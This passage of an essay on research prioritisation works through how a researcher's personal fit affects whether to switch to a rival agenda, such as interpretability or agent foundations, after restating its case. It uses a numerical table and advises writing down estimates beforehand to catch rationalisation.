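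For researchers, the main complication is personal fit, meaning how much more or less productive they would be than a typical person doing the same work. In an invented example, a researcher thinks a year of typical work is worth 10 units on their own agenda and 6 on a rival agenda. Their fit is 1.5 for their own agenda, where they are unusually good, and 1 for the rival's, where they would be average. They then restate the rival's case, pass an acceptance test, and decide that a year of typical work on the rival agenda is worth 9.

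| Situation | Own agenda | Rival agenda | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10 × 1.5 = 15 | 6 × 1 = 6 | Stay |
| After the test | 10 × 1.5 = 15 | 9 × 1 = 9 | Stay |
| If the rival had risen to 16 | 10 × 1.5 = 15 | 16 × 1 = 16 | Move |
| If the researcher's fit estimate had then risen too | 10 × 1.7 = 17 | 16 × 1 = 16 | Stay |

The test raised the researcher's opinion of the rival agenda by half, but the researcher was still right to stay with their own. An observer who looked only at their job would wrongly conclude that the exercise had achieved nothing. The researcher might now recommend the rival agenda to students, or stop advising funders against it. A funder doesn't have to consider the researcher's personal fit, so the funder's comparison has gone from 10 against 6 to 10 against 9. A small difference in cost, or in how much money each agenda already has, could now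 reverse the funder's choice.

Restating the rival's case could also lower the researcher's opinion of their own agenda, since the case may include a good objection to it. If they value the rival at 9, they should move once they value their own agenda below 6, because 6 × 1.5 = 9. A researcher who re-estimates only the rival's value could miss this reason to move.

The last row of the table is the suspicious one, because the researcher's estimate of their own talent rose just enough to cancel their reason to switch agendas. Personal fit is hard to measure, so it is easy to adjust without noticing. If a researcher's estimate of their fit with their current agenda goes up whenever a rival agenda starts to look better, they are probably rationalising. They can guard against this by writing down their estimates of each agenda's value and their fit with it before starting the restatement.

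Some changes in estimated fit would be reasonable. An interpretability researcher who studies agent foundations closely may discover that it needs more mathematics than they know, and lower their estimated fit for it from 1 to 0.7. But they will learn very little about how good they are at interpretability by reading about agent foundations. If their estimated fit for interpretability rises from 1.5 to 1.7, they should be able to point to something they learned about their own work during the exercise.
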